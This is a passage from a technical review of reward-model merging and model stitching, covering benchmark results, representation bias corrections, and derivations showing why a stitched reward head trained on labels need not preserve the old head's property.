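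The Mistral reward model's results are a reason to take this possibility seriously. Before merging, it ranked only 55.0 per cent of the RewardBench maths pairs correctly, 30 points below the merged LLaMA-2 model. But when both models chose among sixteen solutions by a single chatbot to grade-school problems, the unmerged Mistral model picked a correct one 44.2 per cent of the time and the merged LLaMA-2 model 40.5 per cent. Merging raised the Mistral model's score to 85.0 per cent on the pairs but only to 46.6 per cent on the selection test. The two tests differ in difficulty as well as authorship, so style may not fully explain why the results differ. Still, the 17-point gain probably overstates how much merging improved the LLaMA-2 model's ability to detect errors.

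The code pairs are more convincing, because each contains a correct function and a copy with a bug. In the examples Lin and colleagues print, the two differ by as little as one character or one rounding operation, so a reward model can hardly use style to tell them apart. All three LLaMA-2 merges raised accuracy on these pairs by 5.2 to 6.8 points.

But the largest of those gains came from MetaMath, a maths model, not from the programming model. On Auto-J Eval, another benchmark of paired answers, the order was reversed. Programming knowledge is therefore at best part of the explanation. Maths training may improve attention to detail in general, or removing some of the reward training may have helped by itself. Lin and colleagues didn't test merging the reward model with plain LLaMA-2 at the same $\lambda$, which would separate these explanations by removing reward training without adding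 any domain training.

Outside maths and code, the score seems to have kept most of its old behaviour. Accuracy on the remaining Auto-J pairs was 79.2 per cent before merging and 79.3 to 79.7 per cent afterwards. These results don't show what the score rewards within a maths answer, because none of these benchmarks isolates pairs of correct answers that differ in how well they follow instructions.

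Work by Khan and colleagues indirectly supports the favourable reading. They trained specialist versions of Laya for four skills, such as ignoring misleading instructions hidden in a text, then built hybrids that joined the lower half of a specialist's layers to the upper half and readout of the general model. The hybrids kept 78, 100, 44 and 98 per cent of the gains on the four skills, although the 44 per cent figure is very imprecise. Moving only the readout from the specialist to the general model kept none of the gains. An old readout can therefore use a skill that comes from changed lower layers. However, Laya's readout is much larger than a reward head, and its specialists share most of their training data with the general model, so this is one of the easier cases for merging.

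### Text preferences applied to images

A merged backbone that also processes images is a harder test for a reward head trained only on text. Li and colleagues merged an 8-billion-parameter text reward model with the language layers of Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. Both models descend from Llama 3.1. The merged model kept the text model's reward head. Its image encoder and the adapter that passes image information to the language layers came from the vision model.

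They compared weighted averaging with three methods that work on task vectors, meaning the differences between each model's weights and the pretrained ones:

- Task arithmetic multiplies both vectors by a number and adds them to the pretrained weights.
- TIES keeps only the largest entries of each vector and, where the models disagree about whether to raise or lower a weight, follows the direction with more total weight behind it.
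- DARE sets random entries to zero and enlarges the others to compensate.

DARE combined with task arithmetic gave the best result on VL-RewardBench, a test of paired answers about images. The table compares this merged model with the original text reward model, which could not take images as input. The VL-RewardBench figures are percentages of pairs ranked correctly, and the others are accuracies after choosing the best of eight answers.

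| Scorer | VL-RewardBench | TextVQA | MMMU-Pro Standard | MMMU-Pro Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0 | 48.2 | 29.2 | 18.4 |
| Text reward model | 38.9 | 42.6 | 29.8 | 21.4 |
| Merged, with image | 59.7 | 58.8 | 30.3 | 22.4 |
| Merged, without image | 44.5 | 36.2 | 32.1 | 20.8 |

The image accounts for most of the improvement on VL-RewardBench. Without it, the merged model scored 44.5, 5.6 points above the text reward model but still worse than guessing. Adding the image raised the score by another 15.2 points. The head could evidently use some image information, even though it had never received any in training.

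Most of that gain came on hallucination pairs, in which one answer describes things that are not in the picture. The text reward model ranked only 31.4 per cent of these pairs correctly, so it tended to score the answer with invented details higher. The merged model ranked 61.7 per cent correctly. On general instructions, the merged model scored 49.2 per cent, up from 43.2 but no better than guessing.

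The image helped less on MMMU-Pro, a set of difficult academic questions. On the Standard version, the merged model did slightly better without the image, as did Li and colleagues' other four merged models. The researchers suggest that these questions depend more on reasoning, so the coherence of the text matters more than the picture. On the Vision version, the image improved the merged model's score by 1.6 points.

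On TextVQA with no image, the text reward model reached 42.6 per cent and the merged model 36.2. The merge therefore also changed how the head scores text, and made its scores less useful for this task.

Weighted averaging scored lowest of the five methods on VL-RewardBench, at 51.0 per cent. It is also the only one that must remove some reward training to add vision training. Task arithmetic can add both vectors at full strength, which may explain its score of 57.9 per cent. The methods also differ in other ways, and Li and colleagues tuned each one on 400 examples from an image preference dataset.

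### Merging a reward model back into its base

Merging doesn't always add the ability that the head lacks. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that score how well a generated image fits a written prompt, and found that preference training weakens the underlying model's visual skills. HPSv3, a public reward model built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, predicts human preferences about 10 points better than its base. But it did worse on Winoground, which tests whether a model can match an image to the correct caption when two captions arrange the same things differently. HPSv3 scored 66.9 per cent and the base scored 83.4.

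Su and colleagues hoped to restore those skills by averaging a reward model's weights with those of its base model. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on image preferences, then mixed its weights with the base model's in varying proportions.

As the base model's share of the merge increased, preference accuracy fell more slowly than a straight line between the two models' scores would predict, but no mixture beat the unmerged reward model. Visual understanding fell below the straight line and was especially poor in mixtures close to the base model, whose skills the merge was meant to recover.

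The way a model gives its answer may explain some of this. In the comparison with HPSv3, Su and colleagues measured the base model's visual skill by the probability that it would answer "Yes" when asked whether a picture was a good image of the caption. Training a separate head on preferences doesn't necessarily make it use the directions that carry this skill. When they trained a reward model through the same "Yes" probability instead of a separate head, it retained much more visual understanding, but its preference accuracy was about 2 points lower.

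The two vision results also start from different problems. Li and colleagues' reward model had learned from text, so its training had not taught it to judge images badly. Su and colleagues' model had learned from pairs of images that often differed in style and quality as well as in how well they matched the prompt. It could therefore succeed in training by judging attractiveness, and adding weights from the base model would not correct this. Su and colleagues did improve both preference accuracy and visual understanding by adding training pairs with one image and two captions, only one of them correct.

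The experiment also included a comparison missing from the maths study, a merge with the base model. This merge weakens the reward training without adding anything, and it improved neither measure. The gains in maths are therefore less likely to have come only from weakening the reward training, although images and mathematics may behave differently.

### Representation bias

Work on image classifiers measures how far merging displaces the vectors beneath a head. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery for Multi-Task Model Merging*, merged eight classifiers for tasks such as reading digits and recognising road signs. All eight started from the same pretrained image model, and each task has its own head. They define representation bias as the average absolute difference, per coordinate, between the merged model's final vectors and those of the original classifier for the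 task:

$$d = \frac{1}{Nk} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \left| h'_{ij} - h_{ij} \right|,$$

where $N$ is the number of images and $k$ the number of coordinates. Merging methods with a smaller bias gave more accurate classifiers.

For a linear reward head, a given bias sets a limit on the average change in score:

$$\text{average } |\Delta r| \;\le\; k \cdot \max_j |w_j| \cdot d.$$

The limit is loose. With 4,096 coordinates, no weight larger than 0.05 and a bias of 0.1, scores could change by as much as 20 units on average, more than twice the typical reward margins in Skywork. But nearly all of the displacement might also be perpendicular to $w$, and that part would not change the score. A classifier with hundreds of categories depends on many directions, so a displacement is more likely to affect its output than a reward head's score.

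Yang and colleagues' correction, called Surgery, leaves the merged model and the heads unchanged and inserts a small network between them. For each task, the network estimates the displacement and subtracts it:

$$\hat{h} = h' - W_{\text{up}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{down}}\,h').$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The two matrices pass the vector through 16 intermediate values, so for a vector with 512 coordinates the network has about 16,000 weights. Training the network requires no labels. Yang and colleagues ran the same images through the merged model and the original classifier, and adjusted the small network to make the two vectors as close as possible.

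With the ViT-B/32 model, the eight separate classifiers averaged 90.5 per cent accuracy. Merging them by task arithmetic reduced this to 69.1 per cent, and surgery raised it to 80.9. On one task, classifying satellite images, surgery reduced the bias from 0.30 to 0.13 and raised accuracy from 78.9 to 97.9 per cent. The fixed head for that task had failed mainly because its inputs had shifted, and they still contained the information it needed. The small networks learned from the unlabelled test images, so accuracy on other images might be somewhat lower.

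Giving the network twenty times the capacity raised average accuracy to 85.8 per cent, but making it a hundred times larger brought no substantial further gain. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Surgery V2*, traced the remaining shortfall to earlier layers. Bias was present at every layer and grew steadily with depth, because each layer processed the biased output of the one before. They therefore put a small correcting network after every layer. Averaged over the eight tasks, the bias at the last layer was 0.22 without correction, 0.12 with Surgery and 0.06 with the layer-by-layer version. The layer-by-layer version reached 88.6 per cent accuracy, close to that of the separate classifiers. It still worked, with slightly lower accuracy, when the small networks were trained on unrelated public images.

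Matching the original vectors makes sense for the eight classifiers, because each was better at its own task than the merged model. But if the same procedure perfectly matched the merged maths reward model's vectors to the originals, it would restore the original scores and cancel the benefit of the merge.

A developer could limit the damage by training the correction only on ordinary conversation, where the old scores are a reasonable standard. The small network applies to every text, however, so it might still alter the maths vectors. Nobody appears to have tried this with a reward head.

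### Merging reward models with each other

The merges above combine one reward model with a model that has no reward head. When a developer averages two or more complete reward models, the heads are averaged too. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) recounts that Ramé and colleagues (2024) used WARM (Weight Averaged Reward Models) to show that an averaged reward model can be more robust than an average of the separate models' scores. It also takes less compute, since only one model has to run.

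Whether this works depends on how the heads relate to each other. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that averaging the weights of two backbones also averages their hidden states $h_1$ and $h_2$. The merged score is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 + w_2) \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}(h_1 + h_2) = \tfrac{1}{4}\big(w_1 \cdot h_1 + w_2 \cdot h_2 + w_1 \cdot h_2 + w_2 \cdot h_1\big).$$

The first two terms are the original scores. The other two apply each head to the other model's hidden state, as happens when a head is transplanted.

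Suppose we merge two reward models by averaging their heads and features, and each model scores a good response 2 units above a bad one. If both have the head $(1, 0)$ and separate the responses by $(2, 0)$, the merged margin is also 2. If the second model instead has the head $(0, 1)$ and separates them by $(0, 2)$, the merged margin is 1. If the second model has the head $(-1, 0)$ and separates them by $(-2, 0)$, the averaged head is zero and every response gets the same score. Training runs that start from different random heads could end up with different directions like these. Starting every run from the same head reduces this risk.

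The effect of merging depends on the kind of reward model. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* describes averaging pairs of models trained from the same reward model with different random seeds. Ordinary reward models improved slightly. Models that learned by regression on sampled rewards improved more, while models that learned a full probability distribution over rewards got worse. The suggested reason is that merging adds noise to the weights, and training on sampled rewards makes a model tolerate noise better. An output that describes the spread of possible rewards as well as their level can go wrong in more ways.

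*UMM-RM* (2025) avoids the problem of several heads by merging parts of a single reward model. In each layer, eight small networks called experts replace one ordinary block. One expert is always active, and a router chooses among the other seven. All eight start as copies of the same block and train together on preference data. After training, the method merges the experts into an ordinary model, with a weight of 0.75 on the expert that was always active.

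The head learned to score the output of the experts while they were still separate, so merging them changes its inputs too. The method adjusts for this by, in effect, fitting the merge to the head. It uses 1,000 preference pairs to choose how much weight each of the seven other experts receives, and freezes all other parameters. Lin and colleagues used a much weaker version of this step in the maths merge, where they used preference pairs only to choose a single number, $\lambda$.

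### Smooth accuracy and uneven calibration

A merged model can rank answers well and still be badly calibrated, meaning its stated confidence doesn't match how often it is right. Khan and colleagues measured both ranking and calibration in mixtures of Laya's original and fine-tuned weights. The calibration error in the table is the average gap, in percentage points, between confidence and accuracy.

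| Share of fine-tuned weights | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Answers differing from the fine-tuned model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.9 | 29.6 | 26.7 |
| 0.1 | 79.1 | 31.2 | 21.3 |
| 0.3 | 85.1 | 26.6 | 14.4 |
| 0.5 | 89.6 | 16.8 | 7.3 |
| 0.7 | 91.9 | 6.3 | 4.4 |
| 0.9 | 91.5 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 92.6 | 4.0 | 0 |

Moving the first tenth of the way raised accuracy by more than 6 points and made calibration slightly worse. At the halfway point, accuracy was only 3 points below the fine-tuned model's, but the calibration error was four times as large. Anyone choosing a mixture by accuracy alone could easily accept the halfway one.

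For every mixture, Khan and colleagues kept the fine-tuned model's temperature, the number that scales raw scores before they become probabilities. The same happens when someone merges models and uses the result without further adjustment. They mixed the readout along with the rest of the network, so the experiment doesn't isolate a fixed head.

In a reward model, the Bradley–Terry probability serves as a measure of confidence. A merge that halves a margin of 1.5 lowers that probability from 0.82 to 0.68 without changing which response wins. The programming merge probably had a similar effect on code pairs, where the average margin shrank while accuracy rose. A developer could still use its scores to pick the best draft, but one who keeps only pairs with a predicted preference above 0.8 would now discard many that the original model would have kept.

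## Stitched backbones and how a head is carried across

Stitching trains only a small map between two networks and leaves their weights unchanged, so unlike merging, it doesn't need models with a common ancestor. In principle, a developer could use it to attach an old reward head to a completely different language model.

### Joining two networks

The procedure has four steps:

1. Cut one network, the sender, after some layer and keep the lower part. Cut the other, the receiver, and keep the upper part.
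2. Freeze both parts.
3. Train a stitching layer between them, usually an affine map.
4. Run new examples through the joined network and compare its accuracy with the receiver's own.

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) introduced the method in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*. Their receiver was AlexNet, an image classifier whose first guess was wrong for 43 per cent of ImageNet photographs. They replaced its lower layers with those of three other networks, trained on ImageNet, on a scene collection called Places, or on both. The table shows the percentage of wrong first guesses.

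| Cut after | Sender trained on ImageNet | Sender trained on Places | Sender trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| Layer 2 | 46 | 47 | 46 |
| Layer 3 | 46 | 50 | 47 |
| Layer 4 | 46 | 54 | 49 |
| Layer 5 | 50 | 65 | 52 |

The error was above 99 per cent without a stitching layer. Adding one made early layers almost interchangeable, but the fifth layer of the Places network worked much less well with AlexNet.

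Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) turned stitching into a general way to compare networks in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*. Write $h_S$ for the sender's hidden state at the cut, $h_R$ for the receiver's own, $g$ for the receiver's upper part and $s$ for the stitching layer. If $L$ is the error on the task, the stitching penalty is

$$\min_s L\big(g(s(h_S))\big) - L\big(g(h_R)\big).$$

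The stitching layer has to be simple, or it could learn the task by itself. As a check, Bansal and colleagues used an untrained network as the sender. The penalty was high, especially at late cuts, so their stitching layers could not make up for the sender's lack of training.

Joining trained networks added little error. Classifiers that started from different random weights could be joined at any layer with at most 3 points of extra error, and networks that had learned their features without labels could be joined to a conventionally trained one with at most 5. Bansal and colleagues concluded that good networks learn similar representations. Others have questioned this inference, partly because *Model Stitching* (Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues, 2023) showed that late layers of one network could also be joined to much earlier layers of another.

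Bansal and colleagues also found that lower layers trained on 25,000 images improved a receiver trained on 10,000, so frozen upper layers can benefit from a better network beneath them. When the sender had learned only to tell animals from objects, the first half of its layers worked as well as those of a network trained on all ten categories, but the later layers did worse. A reward head reads the last layer, where differences in training matter most.

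### Three ways to fit the map

| Objective | What training minimises | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | $\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(g(s(h_S)),\, y\big)\big]$ | Labelled examples |
| The receiver's own outputs | $\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(g(s(h_S)),\, g(h_R)\big)\big]$ | Unlabelled examples, run through both networks |
| Direct matching | $\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert s(h_S) - h_R \rVert^2\big]$ | Unlabelled examples, run through both networks up to the cut |

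Here $y$ is the correct label and $\ell$ is a loss, such as cross-entropy for a classifier. The first two objectives are forms of task-loss matching. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) reports that the two gave very highly correlated results. Direct matching does not depend on how the receiver uses its hidden states. It also takes less compute, because training never runs the receiver's upper layers and the best linear map has an exact formula.

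Training a map to match hidden states directly can give a quite different result from training it on labels. Lenc and Vedaldi compared the two methods in a related task, where a map inside AlexNet had to undo the effect of turning the image upside down. In the first two layers, direct matching gave about the same classification accuracy and needed fewer examples. From the third layer on, training on labels gave far fewer classification errors, although direct matching still reproduced the hidden states more closely. This can happen because a small error in a direction that later layers rely on can do more harm than a large one elsewhere.

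### What happens when the upper part is one linear layer

Suppose the receiver's upper part is only a reward head, and the stitching layer computes $Sh + c$ from the new backbone's hidden state $h$. As with a linear change in the backbone, the stitching layer and the old head together form a new linear head with weights $S^{\top}w$. This holds even if the two backbones' vectors differ in length. For example, if the old head is $(1, -0.5, 0.25)$ and the stitching layer turns a two-coordinate state $(p, q)$ into $(p, 2q, 4p)$, the score is $p - q + p = 2p - q$, so the new head is $(2, -1)$.

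If a developer fits $S$ to preference labels, training can turn $S^{\top}w$ into any vector, as long as $w$ isn't zero. The old weights then serve only as a starting point, and the result is a refit head.

Direct matching carries the old head across. Ordinary least squares predicts each coordinate of the old hidden state separately, and the best linear prediction of a weighted sum is the same weighted sum of the separate predictions. If the head is linear and the loss is squared error, the stitched head therefore gives exactly the same scores as a new head fitted to the old model's scores, so direct matching is equivalent to matching the receiver's outputs. Either way, the new head reproduces the old model's mistakes as well as its good judgements, as far as the new hidden states allow.

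### Moving probes between language models

Published tests of this idea in language models mostly concern probes. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, joined a smaller and a larger model from each of three families. They trained an affine map $U$ from the smaller model's hidden state $a$ to the larger model's hidden state $b$, and a map $D$ in the other direction, by minimising

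$$\lVert U(a) - b \rVert^2 + \lVert D(b) - a \rVert^2 + \lVert D(U(a)) - a \rVert^2 + \lVert U(D(b)) - b \rVert^2.$$

The first two terms match directly, and the others penalise a round trip that fails to return to its starting point. The table shows each network's next-token prediction loss (lower is better).

| Models | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller below, larger above | Larger below, smaller above |
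|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 Small and Medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

All six joined networks had higher losses than either model alone, though Chen and colleagues describe these losses as close to the originals. With the smaller Gemma model below and the larger above, the joined network's typical probability for the correct token was about 2.5 times lower than the larger model's.

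Probes transferred better than these losses might suggest. Chen and colleagues converted the larger model's hidden states with $D$, then applied the probe weights trained on the smaller model. For the Pythia models, the transferred probe was about as accurate as one trained on the larger model, averaged over eight classification datasets.

The results were less even for probes that read the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands. Because $U$ and $D$ are affine, Chen and colleagues could move an autoencoder to a larger model by building these maps into its weights. Without further training, the moved autoencoders failed to capture 39 to 52 per cent of the variance in the larger models' hidden states, compared with 11 to 21 per cent for the originals on the smaller models. For Pythia, though,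 training from a moved autoencoder took 30 to 50 per cent less computation than training from scratch to capture about 90 per cent of the variance.

Chen and colleagues then applied probes that read between 1 and 50 of these features to the larger model, keeping the probes' old weights. The probes worked reasonably well on most of the eight datasets but poorly on those involving code and language, a failure that an average over all eight would largely hide. Refitting the probes to the same features restored their accuracy, so the moved features still contained the necessary information, but the old weights combined them wrongly, much as in Duan's fine-tuning tests.

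The training text may explain which datasets failed. Chen and colleagues fitted the maps on OpenWebText, a collection of mostly English web pages with little code or text in other languages. Steering vectors also generally transferred better for languages that were more common in OpenWebText. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's hidden states to change what it writes, in this case to make it answer in another language. They moved vectors for twenty languages from the smaller Gemma model to the larger one, resetting only their strength. The moved German vector produced German answers 83 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for a vector made on the larger model. For Greek, the figures were 4 and 87 per cent.

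On average across the twenty languages, moved vectors succeeded 22 per cent of the time and the larger model's own vectors 32 per cent. But for French, the moved vector succeeded 69 per cent of the time and the model's own only 9 per cent, so some of the apparent success of transfer comes from comparison with a weak baseline.

### A reward model for unfinished images

The closest published case to a stitched reward comes from image generation. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image appears. Developers want to score the unfinished images, but most reward models only work on finished ones. One workaround is to guess the finished image in a single step, which is unreliable when the image is still very noisy. Another is to complete the image several times and average the scores, which takes a lot of compute.

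*Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) introduces StitchVM, which joins the lower layers of a diffusion model to the upper layers of an image reward model. The diffusion model already knows how to process noisy input. Most such models work on a compressed version of the image, $z_0$, and the noisy version is

$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise and $t$ runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise). If $u$ is the diffusion model's lower part and $r_{\text{up}}$ the reward model's upper part, the joined score is

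$$V(z_t) = r_{\text{up}}\big(s(u(z_t))\big).$$

The researchers first choose where to cut the two models. For each candidate pair of layers, they fit a linear map from the diffusion model's features on the noisy image to the reward model's features on the clean one, and keep the pair with the smallest error. This step, called direct matching, needs only a few hundred images. The map for the chosen pair is the starting point for the stitching layer, which also has a small nonlinear part.

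They then train the stitching layer together with the reward model's upper layers, while the diffusion model stays frozen. The target is the original reward model's score for the clean image:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\big(V(z_t) - r(z_0)\big)^2\big].$$

A noisy image could have come from many clean ones, and the best possible $V$ gives their average score. In practice, the researchers mainly match the reward model's internal vectors, which carry more information than a single score. They use no preference labels.

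StitchVM therefore departs from ordinary stitching, which freezes both parts. Its results show how well a lightly retrained reward model can imitate the original, but are weaker evidence of whether the old weights would have worked unchanged. The exception is HPSv3, which consists of a vision encoder, a 7-billion-parameter language model and a reward head. The researchers left the language model and head unchanged, and trained only the stitching layer and the rest of the vision encoder to reproduce the visual features that the language model normally receives.

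The table shows results with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The HPSv2 and HPSv3 rows give the percentage of human preferences predicted correctly. The CLIP row gives the percentage of images for which the top-ranked caption was correct.

| Model and test | Original, clean image | $t = 0.1$ | $t = 0.5$ | $t = 0.75$ | $t = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 on HPDv2 | 83.3 | 81.8 | 80.9 | 78.9 | 74.7 |
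| HPSv3 on HPDv2 | 85.5 | 85.0 | 84.5 | 80.9 | 75.7 |
| HPSv3 on ImageReward | 67.8 | 68.2 | 67.6 | 64.2 | 59.7 |
| CLIP on MSCOCO | 57.9 | 56.8 | 52.5 | 32.5 | 3.7 |

HPSv3 lost at most 1 point at noise levels up to 0.5. Some of the decline at higher noise levels is unavoidable, because a very noisy image no longer contains the details needed to determine a preference or identify a caption.

The researchers also used stitched scores in reinforcement learning, which was not tried with the merged reward models in the previous section. They trained the image generator on the sum of two rewards, once with finished images and the original reward models, and once with unfinished images and the stitched versions. The second run took 84.7 GPU-hours instead of 191.5. When the original reward models judged finished images from both generators, the scores were almost identical (0.347 for both on HPSv2).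 Three measures that were not used in training were also equal or slightly higher for the second generator. Training had evidently not raised the stitched scores at the expense of the original ones, which an accuracy test could not have shown.

Even the HPSv3 result is only a partial guide to an ordinary transplanted head, because the unchanged part includes a whole language model, which still produces the hidden state that the head takes as input. An ordinary transplanted head receives the new backbone's states through only the stitching layer.

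### Conditions for a successful stitch

Direct matching needs both networks to process the same content. The StitchVM researchers applied every random crop and colour change identically to both inputs. Chen and colleagues used 180,000 excerpts of up to 512 tokens. Each token gives a pair of hidden states, so they had up to 92 million pairs for training the Pythia and GPT-2 maps. A reward head reads one state per response, so 180,000 responses would give only 180,000 pairs. If there are fewer responses than coordinates in the new hidden state, least squares can usually fit the old scores exactly on those responses and still fail on new ones.

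The paired hidden states also have to come from corresponding positions in the text. Chen and colleagues compared hidden states token by token, so they used only models that split text into tokens the same way. A stitch for a reward head could avoid this restriction by pairing only the final state of each response. But the final token is often a special end-of-sequence marker, and Chen and colleagues left special tokens out of their training data. Their results were weaker when they moved steering vectors between chat models, using vectors computed at the end of a formatted prompt. They suspect the maps had never learned to handle the chat markers. Anyone stitching a reward head should therefore fit the map at the exact token the head reads.

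The equivalent problem for images is that the two networks divide a picture into different grids. StitchVM resizes the diffusion model's grid to fit the reward model's, then adds any special tokens and position information the upper layers require.

The depth of the cut may be the hardest condition to satisfy when carrying a reward head across. StitchVM replaces only the first few blocks of the reward model. With later cuts in CLIP, the matching error rose about tenfold, and retrieval accuracy fell from around 49 per cent to below 5, even after fine-tuning. Among the early cuts, the error did not reliably predict which would work best. The cut with the lowest error reached 48.3 per cent, and the best reached 49.7.

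Transferring only the reward head means cutting the original model at the latest possible point. A language model is a more promising source of hidden states for that head than a diffusion model, because it was built to process text. But a stitched head still takes frozen hidden states as input, and in the earlier Gemma comparison, a head trained on a frozen backbone was much less accurate than a fully trained reward model. If the new backbone has had no reward training, an affine stitching layer can't make up that difference.

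## Why a working stitch does not show that the property survived

Suppose a developer joins an old reward head to a new backbone, trains the stitching layer on preference labels, and finds that the joined model ranks new pairs as accurately as the old reward model did. The same training would have succeeded with almost any other head, so this accuracy is not evidence that the old head still measures the same property.

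### How the old weights drop out

A stitching layer that computes $Sh + c$ from the new hidden state $h$ gives the joined model a head with weights $S^{\top}w$, and training on labels can turn these into any vector, as the previous section noted. To see why, take any vector $u$ with as many coordinates as $h$, and set

$$S = \frac{w\,u^{\top}}{\lVert w \rVert^2}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad S^{\top}w = \frac{u\,(w^{\top}w)}{\lVert w \rVert^2} = u.$$

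The best stitched head for a set of labels is therefore the best linear head for those labels, whatever $w$ was.

Suppose the toy head is $(1, -0.5, 0.25)$ and the new hidden state has two coordinates, correctness and length. If the labels favour longer answers, $u$ is $(0, 1)$ and the stitching layer maps each response to its length times $(0.76, -0.38, 0.19)$, so the head returns the length. If the old head had been $(0, 0, 1)$, the stitching layer would have mapped each response to its length times $(0, 0, 1)$, and every score would have been the same.

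Gradient descent on the stitch $S$ effectively trains a new head, $S^{\top}w$, from the first step, even though the old head's weights $w$ stay fixed. For a pair with chosen state $h_c$ and rejected state $h_r$, a step on the Bradley–Terry loss adds a multiple of $w(h_c - h_r)^{\top}$ to $S$, which adds the same multiple of $\lVert w \rVert^2 (h_c - h_r)$ to $S^{\top}w$. This is the update for an ordinary new head, with the step size multiplied by $\lVert w \rVert^2$. The old weights affect where training starts and how fast it proceeds, so they may still influence the result if training stops early.

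A normalisation layer between the stitch and the head complicates the algebra. With RMSNorm, and with its gains counted as part of $w$, the developer can choose a constant $c$ perpendicular to $w$ with length $C$. Writing $z = u \cdot h$, the score is then proportional to

$$\frac{z}{\sqrt{z^2/\lVert w \rVert^2 + C^2}},$$

which rises whenever $z$ rises. The joined model still ranks all responses exactly as the head $u$ would.

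### Restricting the stitching layer

Allowing only rotations fixes the length of $S^{\top}w$, since a rotation can't stretch or discard anything. But the vector can still point in any direction, and the direction alone determines how a linear head ranks responses. Limiting the rank of $S$ doesn't help either, because the matrix in the derivation already has rank one. Allowing only reorderings of the coordinates would be a real restriction, but *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* notes that reorderings can't match one network's hidden states to another's.

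Keeping the labels out of the fit does help. Direct matching does this by determining $S$ from the hidden states alone. For rotations, there is an exact solution. Let the rows of $H$ be the new hidden states of $n$ texts and the rows of $H_0$ the old ones, with the same number of columns in both matrices. If $H^{\top}H_0$ has the singular value decomposition $U \Sigma V^{\top}$, the best orthogonal map is $S = VU^{\top}$. The weights $S^{\top}w$ are fixed before the labels are used, so a test on labels can fail.

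When the same paper joined image classifiers trained from different random starts, task-loss matching kept most of the accuracy, while direct matching did clearly worse and collapsed at several layers. Success with direct matching is therefore stronger evidence than success with task-loss matching.

Even a small matching error does not guarantee that a reward head will work. If only 1 per cent of the variance in the old hidden states lies along $w$, a map could reproduce the other 99 per cent perfectly and carry nothing that the head can use.

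### Colours, noise and birdsong

The derivation covers a linear head, but stitches trained on labels can mislead in the same way when the receiver keeps many layers. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed this with classifiers for images of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. They trained one network to name the digit while the colour varied at random, and another to name the colour while the digit varied. They then joined the lower layers of the colour network to the upper layers of the digit network with a stitching layer, which they trained on images where each digit always had its own colour.

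The digit network alone classified 97.8 per cent of these images correctly. With the colour network's first layers beneath it, the figure was 99.9 per cent. The same could happen in a reward model, with correctness in place of the digit and length in place of the colour. If the correct answer is always the longer one in the preference data, a head that used to score correctness will do very well on a backbone that encodes only length.

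The colour network might have passed on some trace of the digit's shape, so Smith and colleagues removed the digits. They trained and tested the stitch on plain coloured images, with a receiver that had only seen grey digits. That receiver was 99.0 per cent accurate on digits, and the joined network was 100 per cent accurate on colours, wherever they made the cut. The equivalent for a reward head would be if an old honesty head reached perfect accuracy on pairs that differ only in politeness, once someone had labelled the polite answers as preferred.

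They then repeated the test without a sender. They picked a random point for each category, scattered noisy copies around it, and fed these vectors to the stitching layer as if they were hidden states. At the last three cuts, a public ImageNet classifier sorted the noise into its thousand categories with 100 per cent accuracy, compared with 76.1 per cent on ImageNet photographs. At the first two cuts, its accuracy on the noise stayed below 5 per cent. In a similar test with a digit classifier, accuracy fell as the clusters widened, which suggests that a stitch depends mainly on the categories forming separate groups. If a new backbone separated responses by which chatbot wrote them, and the labels happened to favour one chatbot, an old reward head would appear to work.

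Another test joined an ImageNet classifier to the upper part of a network that identified ten bird species from pictures of their songs, then used the joined network to sort photographs into ten categories. With the cut just before the final linear layer, its accuracy was 88.4 per cent, compared with 78.0 per cent for the original birdsong network on songs. Accuracy was 75.6 per cent one cut earlier and 15.4 per cent at the earliest cut.

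The last cut is the closest counterpart to a reward head, and the derivation also applies to it. If the ten weight vectors of the final layer are linearly independent, a stitch can turn them into any other ten. The 88.4 per cent therefore measures how well a linear classifier can sort photographs using the ImageNet network's features, and the birdsong weights contribute nothing. In the same way, a head trained to score poems could seem to transfer to computer code.

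In perhaps the most worrying case, Smith and colleagues cut a single digit classifier in two, rejoined the halves with a stitch, and trained the stitch with every label moved up by one, so that a 7 counted as an 8. At the later cuts, the stitched network did about as well on these labels as the original did on the correct ones. The equivalent for a reward head is to train the stitch on reversed preference labels. The stitch $S = -I$, which flips the sign of every coordinate, gives $S^{\top}w = -w$. The joined model then prefers whichever response in a pair the original model scored lower, and its accuracy on the reversed labels equals the original's accuracy on the correct ones.

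Some stitches failed. A network trained on images with altered textures reached at most 49.2 per cent when joined to the standard ImageNet classifier, probably because it separated its own categories less well. Penalising large entries in the stitching layer did not reliably prevent misleading joins. A mild penalty left the colour-to-digit joins at 99.9 per cent or better, and stronger penalties that broke some of them also damaged joins between the colour network and itself.

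Bansal and colleagues used an untrained sender to check that the stitch wasn't learning the task by itself. Smith and colleagues found that untrained senders sometimes succeed, because a simple cue such as colour can survive random layers. They describe the stitch and receiver together as "a complex but fixed probe".

### Hidden states that the receiver never produces

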